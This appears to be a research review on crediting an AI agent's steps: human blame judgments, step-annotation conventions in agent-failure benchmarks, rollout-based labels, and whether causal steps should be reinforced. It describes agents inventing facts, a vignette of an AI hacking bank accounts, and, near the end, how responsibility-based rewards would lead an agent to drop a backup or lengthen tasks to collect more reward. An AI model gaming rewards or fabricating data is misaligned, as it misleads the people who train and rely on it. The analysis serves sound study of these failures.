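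Skill also affects blame. Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked 21 people about a goalkeeper who dives the wrong way. Fourteen blamed the goalkeeper more if diving the right way would have put the shot within reach, and the other seven saw no difference. A structural causal model can represent this effect if it includes the goalkeeper's reach, but not if it records only whether the shot was saved.

An unexpected action sometimes earns a person more responsibility and sometimes less. Gerstenberg (2018) proposes that people partly consider what an action reveals about the person, and give credit to the extent that it shows the person will get things right in future. A lucky guess might then earn little credit even if it decided the result. The degree of responsibility doesn't take into account what an action shows about future performance, although this is close to the question of what training should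 reinforce.

Other work also considers who could have taken someone's place. Gerstenberg gives the example of Nine Ball, a hacker so skilled that the rest of the team would have struggled to find a substitute, and argues that this makes her more responsible for the team's success. This argument uses the team's likely replacement for her as the baseline, rather than having no hacker at all.

Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg's *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences* models these judgements by combining what would have happened otherwise with what the action reveals about the person's intentions. People's judgements also depend on effort. In one comparison on a collaborative task, people considered how hard each worker tried or could have tried, whereas language models mostly considered how much force each worker exerted. A language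 model that replaces a human judge might therefore agree with people about the result but divide the credit differently.

### Judging an AI agent

People may also apply different standards to an AI system and a person. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 participants 16 simulated commutes in which a person and an AI assistant shared the driving and arrived late. Partway through, the person decided whether to switch drivers. The commutes came in pairs with the same route and decisions, but the other decision would have got them there on time in only one of each pair. In the examples, the two commutes differed in whether a street they didn't take was congested, which the person didn't know.

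Participants' ratings of the person's responsibility depended on what would have happened after the other decision, which is another case of luck affecting responsibility. A simpler model, based on how much the AI had actually contributed, was enough to predict their ratings of the AI. Counterfactual theories may therefore describe judgements of people better than judgements of AI agents. But the AI in this experiment had a supporting role and the person made the important decision, so the difference might come from their roles.

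Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, described an AI system that hacks bank accounts to make money. About 160 people read one of three versions and rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100:

| What the AI chose | Causality: user, AI | Blame: user, AI |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (the user told it to hack accounts) | 82, 62 | 87, 47 |
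| the method | 51, 80 | 50, 74 |
| the goal and the method | 48, 78 | 49, 73 |

When the user specified the hacking, participants thought the loss would have been about equally likely without the user's contribution as without the AI's, yet they rated the user 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. Counterfactual dependence therefore can't explain the difference, and norm violation can't either, since both did something wrong. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as having little autonomy and held the user responsible for directing it. Formal theories would have to include control or intention to predict this.

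Participants gave the AI no more responsibility when it chose its own goal than when it chose only the method, so autonomy isn't the whole explanation. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the human's and the AI's roles, participants consistently rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, even though the human now did what the AI had done in the original version. In another study, adding the developer to the story reduced the responsibility people gave the user, but not the responsibility they gave the AI.

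These ratings would be difficult to use directly as a training signal. The AI's blame for hacking the accounts fell from 74 to 47 when the user had requested the hack. That may divide the blame fairly, but a developer who wants an agent to refuse such requests would need to discourage the hacking just as strongly in both cases.

In most of these experiments, participants also knew how the contributions combined into the result. After the triangle game, Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggested that people who didn't know the rules would at first judge players by their individual accuracy, and would start to consider what could have happened differently only as they learned how the game worked. Someone reading the record of an agent's run for the first time is in much the same position, and may just blame the steps that look wrong.

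## What do annotators mark when they label an agent's steps?

The first people asked to label a model's steps mostly marked the ones that looked wrong. In later projects on agents, annotators usually look for the step that made a run fail. But these projects define that step differently, and in one of them the annotators were judging correctness. The instructions therefore determine whether a label means that a step was wrong or that it caused the outcome.

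### Correct up to the first mistake

The earliest step labels were for mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* treats mistakes in reasoning as worth measuring in their own right, since in fields such as education the steps themselves may be of interest. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, people labelled about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions, a dataset called PRM800K. They had three labels:

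- neutral, if the step is correct, reasonable and appropriate, and contains only calculations that are easy to check;
- positive, if the step meets these conditions and also makes progress towards the solution;
- negative, in all other cases.

A step can therefore be negative even if the solution later recovers and reaches the right answer. Only the condition about progress concerns the eventual result, and it made little difference in practice. The reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems when the researchers counted neutral steps as good, and for 77.4% when they counted them as bad.

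Annotators stopped labelling at the first negative step. This kept costs down and made the comparison with outcome labels simple, because the step labels added only the location of the first mistake. But the labels can't be used to tell whether the later steps were sound.

Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem. To take part in the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

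In the failed version of the population-density task, both fetches went wrong and the agent calculated with a wrong guess. An annotator applying these instructions would first have to decide whether the fetches were mistakes. If the agent searched two sensible sources that happened to lack the figure, both fetches are neutral, because they were reasonable steps that made no progress. The first negative step is then step 3, where the agent made up a population. If the first source was a careless choice, step 1 is negative and the labelling stops there. Under the theories of causation, however, both fetches caused the failure, whether or not the sources were sensible, and step 3 did not.

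Which step counts as "the first mistake" depends on the labeling convention. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which experts marked the earliest error, a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a model to check proofs, instead marks the first step that isn't justified, even if the step is true. At three successive points in training, its model flagged a step earlier than the experts' in 158, 236 and 379 cases. The paper attributes most of the model's performance gap on ProcessBench to the different conventions, but doesn't test this directly.

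### One decisive error per run

An agent can make a mistake that does no harm, so a list of mistakes doesn't explain why a run failed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test whether models can find the mistake that caused the failure. It consists of 184 failed runs by 127 systems, most of them teams of language-model agents that take turns. Of these runs, 126 have at most 10 steps, but some of the others have more than 100.

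The benchmark's formal definition of a decisive error is counterfactual. For a mistake at step t, we keep everything before it, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and adjust the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". If the run now succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. If there are several, the label goes to the earliest, as in *AgenTracer*.

Suppose both fetches in our failed run were careless. Correcting either one would have made the run succeed, but annotators following the rule would mark only step 1. The two fetches differ only in their order, so if the agent had tried the sources in the opposite order, annotators would have marked the other fetch.

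The definition also leaves open how much we may adjust the later actions. Suppose an agent misspells a search term, finds the right page anyway, and then misreads a number on it. If we may correct the misreading too, then the run succeeds once the spelling is corrected, and the harmless misspelling gets the label. On this reading, the rule always selects the first mistake in a run. If we may change only what follows from the correction, the rule is causal, but it has the same flaw as the but-for test, because a run with two independent mistakes, each enough to ruin it, has no decisive error.

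The annotators' guideline was different again. They first chose the one agent they thought should be held directly responsible, and the guideline allowed "some subjectivity" if they could give reasons. If several agents had made mistakes, they chose the one with the "most serious mistake". They preferred an agent that had made a mistake to one that had only taken redundant steps, and they had to choose an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. They then had to choose one of that agent's steps.

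The most serious mistake may not be decisive, let alone the earliest decisive one. Suppose a different agent carries out each step of our failed run. An annotator could reasonably decide that the third agent made the most serious mistake, because it invented a population figure instead of admitting that it didn't have one. The formal rule wouldn't choose this step, because admitting ignorance would not have given the user the right density.

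Three experts on AI agents split the runs equally. For each run, they recorded the agent, the step, an explanation and whether they were uncertain. Labeling could involve revisiting websites to check whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They discussed these until all three agreed, and then each checked another's labels for consistency. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run.

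Only one expert initially labelled each run, so the consensus shows that the experts could agree on an answer, but not that they would have reached it independently. The procedure also didn't include reruns, so an expert would have had to imagine the corrected run to apply the formal definition.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, dropped the counterfactual test partly for this reason. As they point out, an annotator has neither a perfect replacement for the mistaken action nor a way to regenerate the rest of the run. They instead marked every step that met two conditions:

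1. The step was wrong given what had happened so far. For example, it contained a made-up fact or a faulty tool call, or ignored an error message.
2. The agent didn't correct the error later, and the error contributed to the failure.

Annotators labelled 88 failed runs in this way, marking an average of 1.56 steps per run and as many as 12 in one. Marking multiple steps allows for failures with several causes, which a single label can't represent. But deciding whether a step "contributed" still requires a causal judgement, and the definition provides no test for it.

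Yeh and colleagues also don't count a search that finds nothing as an error, because trying different wordings is a normal way to explore, but they do count repeating the same unsuccessful search. In our failed run, two different, sensible searches would therefore get no blame, and the invented population would get all of it. In a similar run of their own, the agent failed to find the oldest hospital in the United States through Wikipedia and then made up an answer. They traced the failure to the made-up answer, not the search.

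### When experts don't have to agree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how much experts differ when nobody asks them to reach a consensus. The researchers interviewed and tested freelancers, then hired three with at least five years' experience in AI. Each freelancer independently judged every step of 289 runs, which took about 115 hours per person. For each step they marked, the freelancers gave a reason and described what the agent should ideally have done. The resulting benchmark is called MP-Bench.

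All three experts marked 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. When one expert marked a step, a particular colleague therefore also marked it about 48% of the time. These figures leave out the steps nobody marked, on which all three agreed.

In and colleagues call the marked steps "failure-inducing", but they asked the experts to judge whether each action was correct, not whether it induced the failure. The experts also had to mark every repetition of a mistake, and the instructions even allowed for runs that ended with the right answer. The experts were therefore disagreeing about correctness, which might seem the easiest question about credit. Their marks don't directly measure disagreement about causes, but people who can't agree on which steps were mistakes are unlikely to agree on which mistake was decisive.

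In and colleagues propose that experts disagree because they imagine different correct courses of action. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code. If the agents start with code, only the first analyst will see a mistake.

The imagined course is in effect a baseline. An annotator's label depends on it, just as a step's Shapley value depends on a baseline, but nobody else knows what the annotator imagined unless the annotator writes it down. In our failed run, one expert might think the agent should have gone straight to the national statistics office, and mark step 1. Another might accept a quick first search but expect a better second one, and mark step 2. A third might think the agent should have asked the user for the population, and mark step 3. They could mark different steps even if they all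 agreed about what happened and what would have happened otherwise.

The descriptions of ideal actions are valuable because they record these baselines. For the benchmark's answer key, however, In and colleagues used a language model to merge the experts' comments on each step into one reason and one ideal action. They then ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them, so a step that two experts marked for incompatible reasons ranks as high as one that two experts marked for the same reason.

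Different baselines are probably not the whole explanation. The longer runs averaged 33 steps, and an expert could easily miss a mistake that they would acknowledge if a colleague pointed it out. In and colleagues could test this by showing each expert the others' marks and asking whether they had changed their mind. They also support their explanation by noting that a language model gives different answers when they sample it repeatedly. But randomly sampled answers will vary even when a question has only one right answer.

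### Looking for the point of no return

Other researchers have kept the single label but tried to give annotators better information and a more precise rule. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the logs in Who&When contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs, such as prompts. They judged that for at least 21% of the 184 runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the source of the failure from such a log. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has full records of 220 failed runs, some by a single coding agent and others by teams of agents.

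TraceElephant labels the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In our failed run, a good second fetch could still have saved the result after step 1 went wrong, so it labels step 2. Who&When's formal rule puts the label on step 1 instead.

Taken literally, this definition would often point to the end of a run, because an agent could almost always try another source or make a lucky guess. Chen and colleagues make it workable by considering each agent's role. If one agent makes up a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, they blame the second agent's check. The label depends partly on which agents the team was entitled to rely on, so two systems that behaved identically could get different labels because their developers assigned duties differently.

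In *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), annotators trace each failed run of a coding agent backwards. They start with the failing test and find the step that produced the error. They then ask which earlier decision led to that step, and continue until no earlier decision is to blame. They label the earliest decision in the chain.

This works well when each error leads to the next. For example, an agent might misread an error message, edit the wrong file as a result, and then fail the test. It works less well when errors combine. In our failed run, the agent calculated the wrong density from a population figure it had made up, which it needed only because both fetches had failed. Neither failure caused the other, so an annotator could trace the problem back to either one or follow two separate chains. The annotator also doesn't test whether correcting the first decision would have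 prevented the failure.

Under the *CodeTracer* guidelines, a setup step that fails because of something outside the agent's control, such as a network fault, counts as incorrect only if the agent could have avoided the problem. Ambiguous steps count as incorrect by default.

Before any discussion, TraceElephant's three annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. But Chen and colleagues say they divided the runs evenly among the annotators, so it isn't clear how many runs had more than one independent label. For *CodeTracer*, two people independently labelled a random 15% of the runs. Their agreement on the critical step was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, a similar scale.

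The difference in tasks may help explain why these figures show more agreement than MP-Bench. Annotators who look for one step under a shared rule have fewer ways to disagree than people who judge every step by their own standards. The *CodeTracer* annotators also wrote the rules themselves and had a reference solution for each task. Part of their agreement may come from those solutions, which gave everyone the same idea of a correct run, a bias that PRM800K was designed to avoid.

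The table applies each set of instructions to our failed run, depending on whether the agent's choices of source were sensible or careless:

| Instructions | Sensible choices | Careless choices |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | step 3 | step 1 |
| Who&When, formal definition | none | step 1 |
| Who&When, guideline | step 3 | whichever seems most serious |
| Yeh and colleagues | step 3 | steps 1, 2 and 3 |
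| MP-Bench | varies by expert | varies by expert |
| TraceElephant | step 2 | step 2 |
| CodeTracer | step 3 | step 1, step 2 or both |

Only the TraceElephant definition gives the same answer in both columns, because it depends on when the run became hopeless, not on whether anyone made a mistake. Most of the other instructions require annotators to find a mistake before considering its effects. Labels made this way are closer to blame than to causation, and they can't identify a sensible step that happened to cause a failure.

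### Labels for successful runs

We also can't learn much from most of these labels about which steps deserve credit for a success. Who&When contains only failed runs, and Chen and colleagues left 160 successful runs out of TraceElephant. Yeh and colleagues used 103 successful runs to train a model on normal behaviour, but didn't label their steps. PRM800K has a label for good steps, but only 14.2% of its solutions end in the right answer, because the researchers chose convincing wrong solutions.

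*CodeTracer* is an exception. In runs that passed all their tests, Li and colleagues marked two kinds of step that they thought hadn't contributed:

- redundant steps, whose effects earlier steps had already achieved, such as reading the same file again;
- trial-and-error steps, which the agent later reversed or replaced, such as a wrong fix that it overwrote with the right one.

In the original version of our task, the second fetch counts as redundant because it returned a figure the agent already had. This label agrees with methods that credit a step with the change it makes in the chance of success, which gave step 2 nothing, but conflicts with the definitions of causation that treat the two fetches alike. The label also does not depend on why the agent fetched the figure again, so a deliberate check of a doubtful source counts as redundant too.

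Some useless steps fit neither category. For example, an agent might save a copy of a file before a risky edit and never need the copy. No earlier step had done the same thing, and the agent didn't undo the save, so annotators following the detailed guidelines wouldn't mark it. Yet Li and colleagues also describe the marked steps more generally as those that don't contribute to the final solution, which would include saving the copy.

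Conversely, a trial-and-error step can be a cause of the success. Suppose an agent's first fix is wrong, but the way the tests then fail reveals where the real bug is. The agent replaces the first fix with a correct one it would not otherwise have found. The annotator marks the first fix as trial and error because none of its code remains, even though the run would have failed without it.

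## Do marked steps match the steps that change the outcome?

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where people have labelled many steps and a computer can check the final answers. Human labels are expensive, so developers often estimate labels from rollouts, which are fresh continuations from a chosen point. The best-known method is Math-Shepherd, from 2024. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team applied it. After each step of a solution, a model completed the rest eight times. The step's soft label is the proportion of those completions that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 if none does. The team discarded every step after the first step labelled 0.

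Both labels depend on the value after the step, not on how much the step changed it. In the original version of the population-density task, the soft labels would be about 0.8, 0.8 and 1, so the redundant second fetch would get the same label as the first. In the failed version, the chance of success is 0.4 after the first fetch fails and 0 after the second fails, so step 1 would have a 98% chance of a hard label of 1, and the first error would almost always be step 2. If the agent chose its sources sensibly, the first error under the instructions for PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, would instead be step 3, where the agent made up a population.

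### Labels from people and labels from rollouts

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on labels from different sources. They tested how well each model found the first error in ProcessBench solutions and how often it picked a correct answer from eight attempts at a problem.

| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing from eight answers (% right) |
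|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. Human labels worked best overall for finding errors, with the least data. The team's rollout labels did better than human labels on school mathematics (74.0 against 68.2) but much worse on the hardest problems (19.8 against 44.3). When the models chose between answers, the order of the first three rows reversed.

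The team's explanation is that a human label records whether a step is correct, while a rollout label estimates whether the model can still reach the right answer. A model trained on human labels should therefore give a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and a right answer, even though choosing that solution counts as a success in the second test. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the model trained on human labels found the error 38.2% of the time on average, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

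The reversal is weak evidence for this explanation. The gap is one percentage point, every model in the table did worse than a majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%), and Math-Shepherd's data did worse than human labels on both tests. However, the team scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, which makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct, but not if it is a forecast of the final result. Models trained on rollouts did better when the team used only the last score, so the table probably understates how good they are at choosing answers.

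The error-finding test isn't neutral either, because people marked the errors in ProcessBench. A model trained on human labels may do well partly because it has learned the same conventions. Choosing between answers similarly favours rollouts, since both depend only on the final answer. But conventions shared with human labellers probably don't fully explain the error-finding results, because a model trained on the judge's labels also found errors better than one trained on rollout labels for the same 860,000 solutions.

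The team then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the first error was. About 40% remained, but a model trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. A model trained on a larger set filtered in this way scored 73.5 at finding errors and 67.6 at choosing answers, better than any model in the table on both tests.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two matched on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model used, and neither more rollouts nor a more capable model removed the mismatch. Rollouts gave some wrong steps good labels because the model corrected them later, and gave some correct steps bad labels because the model made a mistake afterwards. Using a language model to discard successes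 that came from explicitly revising the step raised agreement, in one case from 61% to 71%.

Xie and colleagues treat these mismatches as noise, since whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on which model finishes the solution. But the step's effect on the outcome does depend on the model. If an agent reliably notices and fixes a certain mistake, the mistake has little effect on that agent's results, and a good rollout label accurately reflects this.

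*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined where rollouts place the first error in 3,400 ProcessBench solutions. Rollouts often placed it too early on problems that were hard for the model, because the model failed even when continuing from correct steps. They placed it too late when the model could recover from the first mistake and failed only after more mistakes. Two developers using different models could therefore get different labels for the same solution.

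### Measuring how much a step matters

A hard rollout label indicates only whether success is still possible. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a model's mathematical reasoning changed its chance of reaching the answer in its original solution. They sampled 50 continuations from each point and calculated the proportion that ended in that answer. A step's importance is its advantage, which here means the change in this proportion, so a step towards a wrong answer can also be important.

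Two steps that look alike can differ greatly in importance. In one solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. This step had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It found a wrong sign, and its chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes this chance by more than 10 percentage points. Fifty continuations on each side of a step are too few to detect such a change reliably, and the worst case would take about 392. They therefore assumed that the chance stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps, which let them pool the continuations from each stretch. A step passes their test if there is at least a 95% probability that the jump exceeds 10 points and the data are enough to locate the jump at that one step.

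To check the test, they split the continuations in half. Of the steps that passed on one half, 97% to 99% also passed on the other, compared with 10% to 36% for a test that treated each step separately. The method is less suited to gradual progress. In simulations where the chance rose steadily over five steps, it singled out one step 81% of the time.

Only about 2% of the steps in the test data were consequential when the smallest model answered without its extended reasoning mode, and about 0.5% with it. These figures leave out jumps that the researchers couldn't place at a single step.

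Du and colleagues then tested whether language models could pick out the consequential steps from the text. This test didn't include people, so the results don't measure how well human annotators would do. Each model saw the problem, the correct answer and the whole solution, and estimated each step's advantage. The researchers scored the resulting rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every consequential step ranked above all the others. Random guessing scores about 0.02.

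Even a perfect judge would lose some points because the measured advantages are estimates. Du and colleagues estimated the resulting ceiling on scores at about 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict labels based on the other half. The best judge without special training scored 0.065. Models trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the ceiling, on solutions with a wrong final answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with a correct one.

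Du and colleagues note that the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which makes the step easy to guess. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than the insight that solves a problem. The contrast also depends on how importance is measured. When Du and colleagues used the chance of a correct answer instead, the trained models did worse overall, and compared with guessing they did at least as well on right solutions as on wrong ones.

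Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, reached a similar result with a different measure. They count a step as important if the model can't reach the right answer once the step is removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge, distinguished important steps from removable ones at most 60% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Small classifiers that read the model's internal activations were right at least 80% of the time. The main labels also came from a method based on the model's internals, which may have favoured the classifiers, but the researchers repeated the test with other labels.

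Even a perfect reader might disagree with a measurement of advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and can get the right answer from any point in its reasoning. A step that works out part of the expression is logically necessary, and a substantially different step might have led to a wrong answer. Yet the step's advantage is zero, because the model was certain to succeed anyway. They don't regard this as a flaw, since the step adds nothing to what one could already predict.

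The calculation in our task would be a similar case if the agent never miscalculated. It would still be a but-for cause of success, and an annotator could reasonably mark it as essential, but its advantage would be zero. Du and colleagues prove a formula that relates the two points of view:

advantage over the other possible steps = advantage / (1 − probability of taking the step).

A correct calculation has an advantage of 0.2 and a probability of 0.8. Dividing the advantage by the probability of a wrong calculation gives 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, so the difference between a correct and a wrong calculation is the whole outcome. If the agent always calculated correctly, the formula would give 0/0. Its rollouts would never contain a wrong calculation, so we couldn't use them to estimate how much one would change the outcome.

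### Finding the decisive error in an agent's run

For agents, researchers usually test whether a method identifies the step that annotators marked in the Who&When benchmark. Bonagiri and colleagues cite the benchmark's original 2025 result, in which the best models identified that step only 14.2% of the time.

Accuracy has since risen a lot. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find the error. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map which steps used information from earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for unusual patterns in the activations of a 9-billion-parameter model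 as it read the run. Later steps often look worse than the mistake that led to them, so this method passes some of the suspicion back to the steps they relied on.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result in 2025 | – | – | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, plain prompting | 43–52% | 25–39% | – |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% | – |
| Deng and colleagues | – | – | 49–53% |

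These rows aren't strictly comparable. For example, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested their method on half of the runs, which included only about 29 long ones.

None of the late-2026 methods reruns the agent. Their models only reason about whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed, or look for signs of an error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that *Who Broke the System?* doesn't rerun the agent either, even though it defines the decisive step by what happens in a rerun with that step corrected. Its judge estimates the result from the log.

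Human labels are harder to compare with the systems that do intervene. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang and colleagues used corrections and inserted errors to label more than 2,000 runs, then trained a model on those labels to locate errors. The model's score on Who&When therefore reflects both how well it learned those labels and how well they match human labels. Bonagiri and colleagues evaluated CausalFlow by whether its edits repaired failed runs, not by whether it chose the same steps as people.

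A method can repair many failures without finding their cause, and its repair rate doesn't measure agreement with people. On programming tasks, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of failures, while a simpler method, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, repaired 80.3%. The simpler method made larger edits, so its successes are weaker evidence of which part of the original answer was at fault.

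A method that agreed perfectly with Who&When would mark the same steps as its annotators, so a developer could use it to replace them. But it would identify the steps that changed the outcome only if the annotators had done so, and they didn't rerun the agents to check.

Agreement can also come from a shortcut, such as always naming the last step. Canale and Soulis cite work by Naagarajan and Streif (2026) in which this strategy was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks, but did little better than chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step. In Canale and Soulis's own test, which rewards only corrections that work, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

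Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because an annotator may have correctly marked a mistaken step even when an intervention shows that changing a different step could have fixed the result.

Deng and colleagues also tested their method on Who&When Pro, where researchers replayed the start of a run exactly and then inserted one error, so they didn't need annotators to find it. On 300 of these runs, the method identified the right step 76% to 80% of the time. The difference between Who&When and Who&When Pro was even larger when a model read the whole run at once. Its accuracy was 15% to 18% on Who&When and 68% to 72% on the inserted errors. Ambiguous human labels may explain part of the difference, but inserted errors may also stand out more than natural ones, and the runs themselves were different.

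### Comparing people's marks with measured effects

The PRM800K comparison is the closest test of human marks, but its labellers judged whether each step was correct, not whether it affected the outcome. There seems to be no published study in which people mark the steps they think changed the outcome of an agent's run and researchers then measure the effects of those steps. Such measurements are uncommon even without human marks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper in which researchers restored a working state partway through a run and let the same agent continue, and the other found three.

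Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that someone who reads a finished run can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite a study that sorted failures into 14 types and found that one type, mistakes in checking the work, was also common in successful runs. An annotator who saw such a mistake in a failed run might well blame it for the failure.

A direct test could use an environment that researchers can restore exactly, such as Canale and Soulis's simulated shop. Several people would independently read both successful and failed runs. For each step, they would record whether it was wrong, whether it changed the outcome, and what the agent should have done instead. Some would learn the outcome only after judging the steps, which would show how much knowing the outcome affects which steps people judge wrong.

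The researchers would then restart the agent just before each marked step and before a random sample of unmarked ones. Without the unmarked steps, they couldn't tell which important steps people had missed. From each point they would try the original action, a fresh action from the same agent, and the annotator's proposed correction. As in Du and colleagues' study, they would split the reruns in half to see how much agreement the measurements allow.

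They would also have to check that a restored run behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of an environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the random number sequence. The final grades never differed, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem.

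The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's test have 66 steps on average, so 50 reruns from every step would mean an average of 3,300 reruns per failed run for each kind of replacement. This large number is another reason to sample the unmarked steps.

The three kinds of rerun would help explain any mismatch. If corrections improved the results but fresh actions didn't, people would be finding mistakes that the agent makes habitually. If both improved the results, people would be finding steps at which the agent did worse than usual. If neither did better than repeating the original action, people would be marking steps that looked wrong but made no difference, or proposing corrections that didn't work.

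## Should the steps that caused an outcome be the ones reinforced?

Even if people could mark exactly which steps caused an outcome, an agent trained to repeat those steps might not improve. People would be judging what caused the outcome of one finished run, but training changes how the agent behaves in later runs.

### A cause that changes nothing

In the backup version of the population-density task, all the Halpern–Pearl definitions count the working first fetch as a cause of the success. But because a reliable backup was available, the chance of success was 0.8 both before and after the fetch, so the fetch's advantage is zero. Reinforcing the fetch therefore wouldn't help the agent. Even if training made it work every time instead of half the time, the agent would still succeed in 80% of runs, because the calculation would still sometimes go wrong.

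One reply is that a working first fetch saves the agent a second one. That is a good reason to prefer it, but the advantage already reflects this if the reward includes a penalty for the second fetch. Suppose the penalty is 0.1. The agent needs a second fetch half the time, so the value at the start is 0.75. A working first fetch raises the value to 0.8, so the step's advantage is 0.05.

A better reply is that backups can become unavailable. If the second source goes offline, a working first fetch raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. An agent trained only on advantages may have become worse at the first fetch while the backup made up for its failures. Rewarding the agent for causing successes would have preserved this skill. But a developer worried about this can disable the backup in some training runs, which gives the first fetch a positive advantage in those runs.

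If we give a step a credit of 1 whenever it made the difference to an outcome, and count harmful effects as negative, its average credit equals how much it raises the chance of that outcome. Suppose an agent saves a copy of a file before an edit that ruins the file one time in five. The copy is a but-for cause of the file's survival in about 20 runs out of 100 and makes no difference in the rest. Its average credit is 0.2, which is how much it raises the chance that the file survives. So the conflict doesn't arise simply because causes concern single runs and advantages are averages.

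The Halpern–Pearl definitions also count steps that would have made a difference only under some contingency, and this extra credit doesn't average out across runs. In the backup version, the first fetch would get credit in every successful run in which it worked, although it never affected whether a run succeeded. The contingencies bring the definitions closer to our judgements of particular cases, but they also make them less useful for learning.

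An agent can learn the average effects of its actions from its own experience, as Schulte and Poupart argue, so a developer who only wants the agent to succeed more often doesn't have to determine what caused each success.

### Paying for responsibility

A developer might reward steps in proportion to their degree of responsibility. Under Halpern's later version, the first fetch has a degree of 1 without a backup and 1/2 with one, so the agent earns less for the same fetch if it takes the precaution of adding a backup.

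This can change which policy is best. Suppose the first fetch works 90% of the time and the calculation works 80% of the time. The developer gives each step a reward equal to its degree of responsibility for a success, and no reward for a failure.

- Without a backup, the agent succeeds in 72% of runs. Both steps are necessary, so each success pays 2, and the average pay is 1.44.
- With a backup that always works, the agent succeeds in 80% of runs. A success pays 1.5 if the first fetch worked and 2 if the agent needed the backup, so the average pay is 0.8 × (0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2) = 1.24.

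An agent that maximises its reward would drop the backup and fail more often. The problem appears whenever the first fetch works more than 80% of the time, so it affects the agents that need their backups least often. An agent could also increase its reward by making a task longer. A direct route with one necessary step and a 90% success rate earns an average reward of 0.9, while a route with three necessary steps and a 60% success rate earns 1.8.

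The natural fix is to rescale the degrees so that they add up to the return, as Shapley values do relative to a baseline. Every success then gives a total reward of 1, and the agent with the backup once again receives more on average, 0.8 against 0.72. But the first fetch's share still falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when there is a backup. If a training method gives each step only its own share, it will reinforce good fetches less in agents that take precautions.

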